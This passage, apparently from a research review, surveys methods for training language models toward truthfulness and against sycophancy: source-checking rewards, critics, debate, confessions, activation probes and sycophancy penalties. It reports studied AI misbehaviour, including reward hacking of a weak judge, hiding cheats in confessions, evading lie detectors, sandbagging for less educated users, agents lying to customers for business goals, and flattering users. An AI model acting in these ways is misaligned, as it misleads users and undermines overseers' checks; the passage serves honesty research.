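where W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and λ and μ set the weights. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 gets 0.73 from the first term. With λ at 0.01 and μ at 0.1, it gets another 0.03 for detail and 0.1 if the judge prefers it.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different parts of this formula and averaged the results over six sets of questions.

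| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | How often a judge preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The second reward produced the best factual scores, but its answers were the least popular because the model padded them with true but irrelevant general statements. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was said that he was an immigration attorney, then recited many correct facts about immigration law. Such answers come close to ignoring the question, but they don't show indifference to truth, since the model stuck to true statements. The remedy was to put back a small reward for approval.

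Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. A model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" also gets 1.

This reward made a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters more selective. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5. On short questions, the rate of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When the researchers told the model to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before training, so training seems to have changed which answers it gives without changing its underlying knowledge.

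After the same model was trained with a judge that rated overall quality without looking anything up, its rate of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. A smaller model's rate rose from 66.2% to 68.1%, though both models made slightly fewer errors on short questions. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised this judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The increases are small, but expected if the judge rewards thoroughness more than accuracy.

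Checking answers against sources has its own weaknesses. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the all-or-nothing reward led to very short answers, which have few chances to be wrong. The reward also penalises only contradictions, so an invented detail that the retrieved pages never mention goes unpenalised. The researchers dropped training prompts for which they found fewer than three pages, which probably excluded many of the obscure subjects on which models are most likely to make things up. However, their test of long answers required evidence for each claim, and false claims still fell sharply, so the model doesn't appear to have learned to invent many such details.

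Checking also takes a lot of time and computing power. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, but they needed 32 high-end processors for the checking alone. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that avoids live searches by preparing a factual checklist in advance and training a reward model on what the original model reliably knows. This takes less computing power, but it can't catch errors that neither the checklist nor the reward model covers.

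### Critics, debate and easier answers

If looking up every claim is impractical, another model can point out possible errors to the judge. Confirming a specific error is usually much easier than searching a long answer for one.

OpenAI researchers tested critic models on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). The critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also invented bugs, which suggests that a critic rewarded for persuading a judge can become indifferent to truth too. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms.

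Debate gives the judge two opposing advocates. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and model judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which had only one advocate, judges made more mistakes as the advocate became more convincing. Debate may avoid this problem because a debater can win by exposing the other side's invented evidence.

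A third option is to train models to write answers that are easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this with school maths in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small verifier to judge solutions from a model that alternated between two roles. The model earned reward for correct and convincing solutions in its helpful role, and for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier in its sneaky role. As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful solutions and worse at checking the sneaky ones. The helpful solutions were correct less often than those from a model trained only for correctness.

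These experiments mainly show that judges can do better with help. They provide much less evidence on whether a chatbot trained on those judges' verdicts would make fewer false claims in ordinary conversation. Debate also works best when one side can point to something the judge can verify, such as a quotation, which is not possible for many disputed claims.

### Rewarding a separate confession

Another approach is to reward the model separately for admitting what was wrong with its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a message prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and mention any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this confession for accuracy and completeness. The score doesn't affect the reward for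 the answer, so the model isn't penalized for confessing. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, confessions replaced the usual training 25% of the time.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of all cases. Those cases include ones where it behaved well, so it failed to confess to more than 4.4% of its misbehaviour.

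One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly accepted this. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model was admitting nearly all of its failures.

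*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with an example. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the reward model with a cheat. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. Denying the cheat in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but the model does better to admit it and show how it worked if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time. In the logic experiments, whether models stayed honest also depended on whether a proof or a bluff was more likely to succeed, but here the proof is easy to supply.

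The argument is weaker for subtle misconduct. Suppose a judge would notice a complicated cheat only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it and mark it inaccurate 5% of the time. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model does better by confessing to something trivial and leaving out the cheat.

OpenAI found that most missed confessions occurred because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. So a model could confess to inventing a date only if it registered at some level that it had no basis for the date. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer questions honestly and still not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. In their follow-up tests, training generally made the model more likely to admit misbehaviour. On a test of deliberate underperformance, training made it less likely to do so, mostly because the model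 admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

Training a model to admit factual errors can also make it more likely to admit to secret objectives. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They later gave the model secret objectives in much longer tasks and told it not to reveal them. When questioned, the trained model nearly always admitted to having a secret objective, whereas the original always denied it. But the trained model was no less successful at carrying out the objectives. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, taught agents to report their own covert misbehaviour as it happened, so that far less of it went undetected.

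OpenAI acknowledges that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." Penalising any answer the model confesses to would probably ruin the method, because training would then discourage confessing.

### Can a judge verify honesty from text?

A confession is still only text, and Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that text can't be enough for a judge who can do only limited checking. In their example, a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't.

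The first theorem concerns a model that sees only the question. To count as honest, the model must give the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε if the study exists and abstain with probability at least 1 − ε if it doesn't, where ε is the failure rate we are willing to accept. The model can't tell whether the study exists, so it would have to meet both requirements at once. This is impossible for any ε below 0.5, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. With ε at 0.1, they would add up to at least 1.8.

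The proof is correct, but it assumes that the model would be the same whether or not the study existed. A real study may appear in the training data and change the model's answer. The theorem therefore applies only to facts that had no effect on the model, and for those it would hold even if judges could see everything inside the model.

The second theorem is more relevant to training. The model can read documents that reveal whether the study exists, but the judge lacks the resources to check. The conclusion therefore looks the same to the judge whether or not the study exists, and earns the same average reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no training method relying on this judge can teach the model to state the conclusion when it is true and abstain when it isn't. They add that judges tend to prefer a plausible answer to an abstention, which favours fabrication.

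This follows only if the claim is always impractical to check and the model learns nothing useful from claims that the judge can check. Neither assumption holds in general. A judge who can't check every answer can check a random sample thoroughly, and auditing a fifth of answers was enough in one of the coding experiments. Models also generalise, as the Qwen models trained by Chen, Asai and colleagues did when they learned to abstain on question sets that weren't part of their training.

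The proof also doesn't justify its step from equal rewards to equal behaviour. A model that reads different documents in the two cases can respond differently to the same reward, and equal rewards don't remove a preference for the truth that it already has, as in the earlier example of the two bridge dates. The theorem does show that rewards for claims nobody can check won't by themselves teach honesty about those claims.

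Mason and Anand restrict their results to checks on a system already in use, because judges may have much more time during training. This restriction fits poorly with a theorem about learning and with their statement that the results cover RLHF.

Adding judges provably doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous judge passed on. This limit doesn't apply to a critic who rereads the answer or opens a source.

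Mason and Anand's experiments are more useful to a developer than their theorems. They put 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, to four small models. The models' stated confidence tended to be higher for fabrications than for correct answers. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was a better sign of fabrication. They used entropy to decide which answers to check, and compared this with checking the longest answers.

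| How they chose answers to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |

Overall accuracy was 75.8% before checking. Checking a random 30% of outputs would have raised it to about 83% if every check had fixed whatever error it found. The length of a text gives some information about honesty, but entropy gives more. Entropy fails on references because models produce fake citations fluently and have more trouble recalling real ones.

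### Rewards from inside the model

Mason and Anand didn't train models on entropy, and they leave open whether it would stay informative if they did. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a different internal signal. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to label claims in long answers from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

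During training, a probe flags a claim that is probably false, and the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Another probe estimates whether a retraction or correction has fixed the problem. The reward is that estimate multiplied by ratings for how readable and relevant the response is.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 13 came from the retractions and corrections themselves. The remaining 35 came from leaving these in the text, which led the model to make fewer false claims in what it wrote next. So a user who runs the trained model without the probes would get only a small part of this benefit. The probes also missed 44% of false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of those they caught.

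The model itself made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so its reduction didn't come from saying less. The method was also cheap. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

The probes were also nearly 15 percentage points better than Gemma's own written ratings at choosing the best of 256 attempted corrections. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about which corrections were good that its written ratings didn't reflect.

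A model might learn to avoid the detector instead of telling the truth. Prasad and colleagues took their training signals from a frozen copy of the original model, so that the trained model couldn't earn reward just by changing its own activations. They found that the trained model learned the intended behaviour, but accept that longer training might change this.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, gave simulated judges a detector that read a model's activations. Some of the resulting models were honest, while others kept deceiving in ways the detector missed. Honesty was more likely when the detector was more accurate and when training kept the model close to an honest starting point. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports both outcomes in a more realistic coding task, and finds that a model's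 internal signals can shift during training even when the model isn't penalised for being caught. So a detector that worked at the start needs retesting later against answers that someone has checked by other means.

### Cost, coverage and effect

| Method | Main cost | Use when the judge can't check the claim | Effect on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed judgement | Simulating what happens after each answer | Only if the simulator knows the outcome | Rarer in shopping advice |
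| Source checks | Searches and a checking model for each answer | Little, because there may be no relevant source | Rarer, but answers may become too short or padded |
| Critics and debate | Extra models and more of the judge's time | Some, if a flaw shows in the argument | Easier to notice; little evidence that they become rarer |
| Confessions | A second output and its reward model | Some, if the model registers that it had no basis | Easier to notice, but not rarer |
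| Internal signals | Labelled examples, then very little | Potentially the most, but hard to confirm | Rarer with a good detector, possibly harder to notice with a bad one |

Source checks have the best evidence for reducing false claims and would be a sensible default for factual questions. A developer could use an internal signal to choose which answers to check, as Prasad and colleagues suggest doing when a probe is unsure. The developer could also keep a separate detector out of training to test whether the model has learned to evade that signal.

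Internal signals are the most promising option for questions that judges can't check, but they are also hardest to evaluate on those questions. The probes in *Features as Rewards* were trained on claims that Gemini could look up. They may work equally well on claims that nobody can look up, since the model might represent its uncertainty in the same way for both, but researchers can't measure the probes' accuracy on those claims without knowing which are true. They could partly test this by training a probe on easy questions and trying it on ones that only specialists can answer, or by collecting predictions and waiting to see which come true.

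## What happens when the model can tell what the judge thinks?

In Petrocelli's second experiment, students bullshitted about as much for a professor who agreed with them as for no reader at all. A chatbot can often write for a reader who agrees with it, because users tend to reveal their opinions when they ask a question. In some kinds of training the same users rate the answers, so a model could earn approval by supporting the user's opinion.

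### How training amplifies agreement

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think it does. It doesn't, but a model will sometimes agree anyway. Shapira and colleagues prove that approval training makes a model agree with such false beliefs more often if, among the starting model's own answers, agreeing correlates with high reward, and less often if correcting the user does.

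For answers that either agree or correct, the result is

new agreement rate = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × c)

where p is the starting model's agreement rate, a is the average of e^(r/β) over its agreeing answers, and c is the same average over its corrections. As before, r is the reward and β is the price of drifting from the starting model.

Suppose the model agrees 30% of the time before training, corrections score 0, and agreeing answers score 0.5. With β at 1, a is 1.65 and c is 1, so the new rate of agreement is 0.495 / 1.195, or about 41%. With β at 0.5, it is about 54%.

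If the model is already sure that muscle doesn't turn into fat and agrees only 2% of the time, the same half-point lead raises the rate to just 3.3%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence in its own knowledge effectively protects a model, which fits the idea that ignorance makes bullshit more likely. But that protection depends on gentle training. With β at 0.1, the same lead would raise the rate from 2% to 75%.

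Harder training doesn't always increase sycophancy, though, because a few very high scores can outweigh the rest. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, and with β at 5 the agreement rate rises from 30% to 31%. With harder training, at a β of 1, it falls to 7% because training concentrates on the corrections that score 5.

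The researchers tested whether real reward models favor agreement or correction. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each. They then scored the answers with three publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

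They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the theory predicts, choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others.

The reward favoured correction on most prompts, so the higher-scoring answer was usually the true one. The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain. The researchers got the agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user and never admit that the user might be wrong. Those answers may have sounded warmer or more assertive, and the reward models may have scored them higher for their tone. The reward models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

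### Where the bias comes from

A reward model that favours agreement has presumably learned to do so from its raters. Shapira and colleagues work out how biased the raters have to be for this to happen. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correction, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, then average over all pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes the raters' choices, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when this mean is positive.

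Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs even when the average log-odds of choosing it is negative, because a strong dislike of obvious falsehoods can outweigh a mild preference for agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so blatantly wrong that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of pairs, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward leans slightly towards correction.

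The model is biased towards whatever the user believes, so it can favour opposite sides of the same issue with different users. Balancing the training data between left-wing and right-wing users won't remove this bias.

Raters might reward agreement because it seems kind or supportive, even if they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it, though ChatGPT's users had already been rating answers to their own prompts.

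### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update had introduced a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". For example, if the main reward scores a correction 0.5 points above an agreeing answer, but the user-ratings reward scores the agreeing answer 0.8 points above the correction, the combined reward favours agreement by 0.3 points.

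User approval influenced OpenAI's decision to release the new model as well as its training. Before the release, the company gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

This isn't a clean experiment on users as judges, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, as calling it risky to include such data at all. OpenAI still describes the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It promised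 to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even if users liked the model.

### Answers that change with the asker

A model could also adjust to a user's views without flattery. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models to political questionnaires. They kept the questions and answer options the same and changed only what the asker said about themselves, for example "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

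The main test used 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. For each one, the researchers checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents. On 30 questions, they also had the models say which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Who is asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats | How often the model thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
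|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

All six models leaned towards Democrats by default and towards Republicans when a conservative asked. Their answers changed little when the asker claimed only to be a university researcher, so the models weren't just reacting to an introduction.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models' default answers may already be partly tailored to the person they assume is asking. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies, and they expected this person to want the Democratic answer nearly as often as they expected it of a declared progressive. On the study's main measure, the models' answers shifted eight times as far towards a conservative asker as towards a progressive one, which would make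 sense if the models already assumed the asker was progressive.

But the models also had less room to move left. The researchers take it as a sign of accommodation that the models with the strongest default lean moved furthest right. However, there were only six models, and the shift is calculated from the default score, so the correlation could arise in other ways. The models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for an answer that suits a conservative, in which case they were following an instruction.

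Even so, the models' shifts resemble those of Tetlock's participants, who moved towards their audience's views when they knew them. The models' shifts seem far larger, although the two experiments used different scales. The results show that the view a model presents can depend more on who is asking than on anything stable in the model. Because most of the questions ask for opinions, the results aren't evidence of a model saying something it represents as false. It's also unclear whether approval training caused the shifts, because the experiment didn't include the same models before that training.

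### Pressure on an auditor

More recent models don't simply side with whoever is talking to them. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, work for a senior associate on an audit team. Each model had to estimate what a fictional company should have recorded in an account. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the auditors expected $1.95 million. The company gave two reasons for the gap but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported $1.4 million.

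The models usually found the supported figure. Then the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague on the team, or the client's chief financial officer said the estimate was too high or too low and asked the model to reconsider, without offering any evidence.

When the CFO wanted a lower figure, which would make the company look more profitable, the six GPT-6 and Claude models complied in 2 of 371 trials. They also rarely lowered their estimates for the partner or the colleague. But they raised them in 25% of trials when the partner asked for a higher figure and in 19% when the colleague did, compared with 4% when a message just asked them to confirm or revise. When the partner asked, the rate ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

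Two smaller open models complied much more often. Gemma 4 31B lowered its estimate for the partner every time, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 43 of 48 trials.

Wang also tested implied bribes, in which the partner hinted at a promotion or the CFO hinted at a job. Models gave way in 3.5% of these trials, compared with 13% when the partner or CFO added an irrelevant remark about a meeting or an office move. After the CFO's hint, the models referred the matter to a more senior auditor 82% of the time.

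Auditing standards explicitly state that a client's opinion isn't evidence, while a partner's comments are a legitimate part of the work. The models seem to have learned this difference. When they yielded to pressure, it was mainly toward higher figures, which auditors regard as cautious, though a figure above what the evidence supports is still wrong. So the best current models can resist a judge whose wishes are obvious, at least in a job with written rules about whom to believe. There are no such rules for answering a user's question about muscle and fat, and the pressure in this experiment was mild.

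### Penalising agreement

The most direct remedy is to take reward away from answers that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

penalty = β × ln(a / c)

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example where agreement rose from 30% to 41%, a penalty of half a point brings the agreement rate back to 30%. The resulting model is the closest to what ordinary approval training would have produced, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model did, so it should keep most of the other benefits of that training. But it still endorses 30% of a user's false beliefs, so much of the problem remains.

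The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer has to know which of the user's beliefs are false. Where the developer knows that, a checker could reward correct answers directly. Penalising all agreement would remove the need to know, but it would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. If a model agrees with a correct user 90% of the time and both answers otherwise earn the same reward, a half-point penalty with β at 1 lowers the rate of agreement to 85%.

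The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A model can endorse a belief without saying "yes" by choosing which facts to mention, and training against an imperfect detector may teach it to do that. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several answers.

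### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to avoid the need for correct answers. They used the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Respondents answer a question and predict how others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than respondents predicted.

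Here the respondents are 64 answers from the same model to the same true-or-false question, after a user has pushed one side. An answer's basic score is

ln(share of responses that gave it / predicted share)

Suppose the user insists that a false statement is true. If 60% of the responses say "false" and the group predicted 50%, "false" scores 0.18 and "true" scores −0.22. The group can predict from the prompt that some responses will repeat the user's opinion, so the user's answer shouldn't be more common than predicted. The model's own belief is harder to predict from the prompt.

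This works only if the predictions are good. If the group had predicted that 70% would say "false", the same set of answers would give "false" a reward of −0.15 and "true" a reward of 0.29, and training would encourage sycophancy. The full reward therefore includes a second score for accurate predictions. The researchers prove that, with a large enough group and the best possible predictions, honest answers earn more on average than sycophantic ones.

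Before training, a model with 3 billion parameters changed its answer on 23 of 100 test questions when a user expressed an opinion. After training, it changed its answer on 4, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Ordinary training on examples with known answers did slightly better with about an eightieth of the compute, so the method is useful mainly when nobody knows the answers.

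The results were weaker in four other small models. Three of them changed their answers slightly more often after training when given the ordinary prompt, though one of those three had little sycophancy to begin with. But all five models held out longer, on average, when the user kept pushing. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each experiment once, and they can't explain why rewarding only the predictions also cut answer changes by 14 points.

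The method is unusual because it rewards a model for reporting what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. This makes it a remedy for indifference to truth but not for error. It doesn't remedy lying either, because on true-or-false questions, a group of responses that all state the opposite of what the model believes can earn as much reward as an honest group. The researchers rely on models starting out mostly truthful, so a model would have to pass through less rewarding mixtures of truth and lies before it lied consistently.

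Without the reward for predictions, the model gave the same answer to nearly every question. Such a model rarely changes its answer to suit a user, so it can look free of sycophancy even though its answers no longer depend on the truth. Developers who measure sycophancy by counting changed answers should also check accuracy.

### Changing what the judge knows

A simpler idea is to remove the user's opinion from the prompt before the judge sees it. A judge who reads only "Can muscle turn into fat?" has no reason to be supportive of a user who thinks it can. The judge might still share the mistake, and an answer that begins "You're right" would reveal the user's opinion. The judge also has to see the opinion when the user needs a reply to it, such as when they ask whether their argument is sound.

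Neither Shapira's group nor Mytsyk's tested what happens when the model can tell what the judge thinks. The nearest evidence comes from hiding the user's opinion from the model. Mytsyk and colleagues cite work by Dubois and others, who rephrased the user's assertion as a neutral question before the model answered. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

Using judges other than the user would address a different cause by breaking the link between the user's beliefs and the judge's. But an independent judge who can see the user's opinion may still reward a kind answer. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research that found raters tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. A developer would probably need to use independent judges and also hide the user's opinion from them where possible.

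Independent judges may also help because, if they disagree and the model can't tell which of them will rate an answer, it has no single opinion to aim for. Tetlock's participants thought most carefully when they didn't know their audience's views. But a variety of judges would help less with common misconceptions, such as one about muscle and fat, because judges who differ on politics may still share them.

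### Indifference or a rival aim?

A sycophantic model might be indifferent to truth, or it might give truth some weight but give approval more. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) take roughly the second view in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They describe sycophancy as putting support, which is often good, ahead of evidence and correction. Frankfurt would probably not call this bullshit, because the speaker still gives truth some weight.

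In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six older models and found that all of them adopted a user's wrong suggestion more often on questions they had originally got wrong than on those they had got right. OpenAI's o3-mini, reasoning step by step, did so on 7.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 1.3% of those it had got right. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 45% and 17%, while for GPT-3.5 the gap was under 3 points. Getting a question right is only a rough sign of knowing the answer, but the models seemed to resist more when they knew more, whereas a model that gave truth no weight would resist equally often either way.

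Evidence from moral dilemmas suggests the same. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models give their positions on a seven-point scale, then showed them an argument for a different position. The models typically moved 30% to 50% of the way towards a position one or two points from their own, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards one at least four points away. A model that valued agreement for its own sake would presumably have moved further towards the distant positions. However, some of the arguments may have reasonably persuaded the models, and the pattern didn't appear in a small set of factual questions.

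So sycophancy looks more like a rival aim than complete indifference. But the formula for amplification suggests that a rival aim can produce something close to indifference where a model has little information. A fixed reward lead for agreeing multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. With a one-point lead and β at 0.5, that factor is 7.4. A model that gives the user's claim a very low probability, and would have agreed 2% of the time, now agrees 13% of the time. A model with no information either way, which would have agreed half the time, now agrees 88% of the time, and it will agree just as often with another user who asserts the opposite.

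## Do models stay truthful when they expect no check?

Developers can check only some of the claims a model makes during training, and users will later ask it about many subjects where nobody checked its claims. A model that has learned to report what it represents as true should stay truthful on those subjects, but one that has learned to be careful only with claims that somebody is likely to check may not.

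Petrocelli changed what people expected with a sentence about how well the scorers knew Jim. The most similar experiments on models keep the question fixed and change the information in the prompt about who will read the answer or whether anyone will check it.

### Readers who know less

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues told models that the user was either very educated or very uneducated, then asked questions from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. The models gave less accurate answers to the uneducated user, which the researchers called sandbagging. They didn't report how the models answered a user with no description, so the gap could mean that models did worse than usual for the uneducated user or better than usual for the educated one.

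In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small Llama 3 model with and without a short biography of the user before each question. All three models got significantly fewer TruthfulQA questions right when the biography described a less educated user. The effect was weaker on science exam questions, and for GPT-4 it was too small to be reliable.

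Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusing to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 almost never refused, so it must have given more wrong answers.

An uneducated reader is less likely to catch a mistake, so these models may have behaved like people who expect no check. But such a reader is also more likely to hold the misconception, and the models may have been matching their answers to the reader's likely beliefs. Such matching would explain why the effect was weaker on science questions, which weren't designed around popular errors, though those questions were also easier for the models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also admit that the biographies were caricatures.

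Newer models don't consistently give experts more information. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had six models advise twelve imaginary smokers and counted how many of seven kinds of fact each answer mentioned. Five of the models mentioned fewer kinds to self-described experts than to novices. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 2.7 for experts and 4.2 for novices. But leaving the basics out of a reply to a lung specialist isn't dishonest, and the researchers didn't score whether the claims were true. The imaginary experts and novices also differed in occupation and smoking history.

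In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found that five open models wrote answers of similar length for patients and physicians, averaging 259 and 268 words, but shorter ones for an anonymous user, averaging 188. The researchers had planned to score the answers' completeness but measured only their length.

*Pushback in a Haystack* comes closer to measuring truthfulness. In this 2026 study, seven models received false statements, such as that sunspots increase every hundred years. One prompt asked whether the statement was true. In another, a student asked for study resources about it, and in a third, a professor asked for academic papers. Most models challenged the statement less often when asked for resources or papers than when asked whether it was true. They also challenged it less often when it supposedly came from a textbook than from a friend.

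When models did object, they seem to have been blunter with students than with professors. Fear of being caught would make them blunter with professors, who are better placed to catch a model's mistake. But a professor's word is also better evidence that a statement is true, and the two users asked for different things, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the user's expertise.

A more informative comparison is between asking models to verify a statement and asking them to find papers about it, because they often failed to mention errors they could recognise. Starting the reply with "Wait a minute" made them object more often, and in English some objected as often as when the user asked whether the statement was true. But it also made them sometimes object to true statements.

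### Customers who might check

A customer-service agent may have a reason to mislead somebody who can look up the facts. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models on cases such as a customer who was entitled to a refund that the company would rather not pay. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was owed. They then gave it a business objective that favoured denying the claim, without telling it to lie. They scored only the cases where the model had answered the neutral question correctly.

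A simulated customer began with high, medium or low trust in the agent, and checked the company's policy more readily when trust was low. The models lied in 24% to 25% of cases at every level of trust. Among the eleven models that lied most, the customer caught 72% of lies at low trust and 32% at high trust, so the models didn't adjust to a large difference in the risk of being caught.

However, the models had to infer from the conversation how trusting the customer was, so they might still respond to a warning that the customer would check. The models also differed far more from each other than each did from one customer to another. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases.

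Models seem to respond to checking when they get feedback on its effects. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes games in which five models reported how much various factors mattered and got feedback over several rounds. They hid fewer factors when their reports didn't affect what was audited. If calling a factor irrelevant makes an audit of it less likely, a model can raise its score by hiding that factor. But learning from feedback how an audit works is different from expecting one at the outset.

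Telling models that someone is watching can also change how they write. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, had copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether AI is conscious. The models' vocabulary became more varied when they were told researchers were monitoring the debate than when they had an audience but no monitoring. The topic has no agreed answer, so the experiment can't show whether monitoring made the models more truthful.

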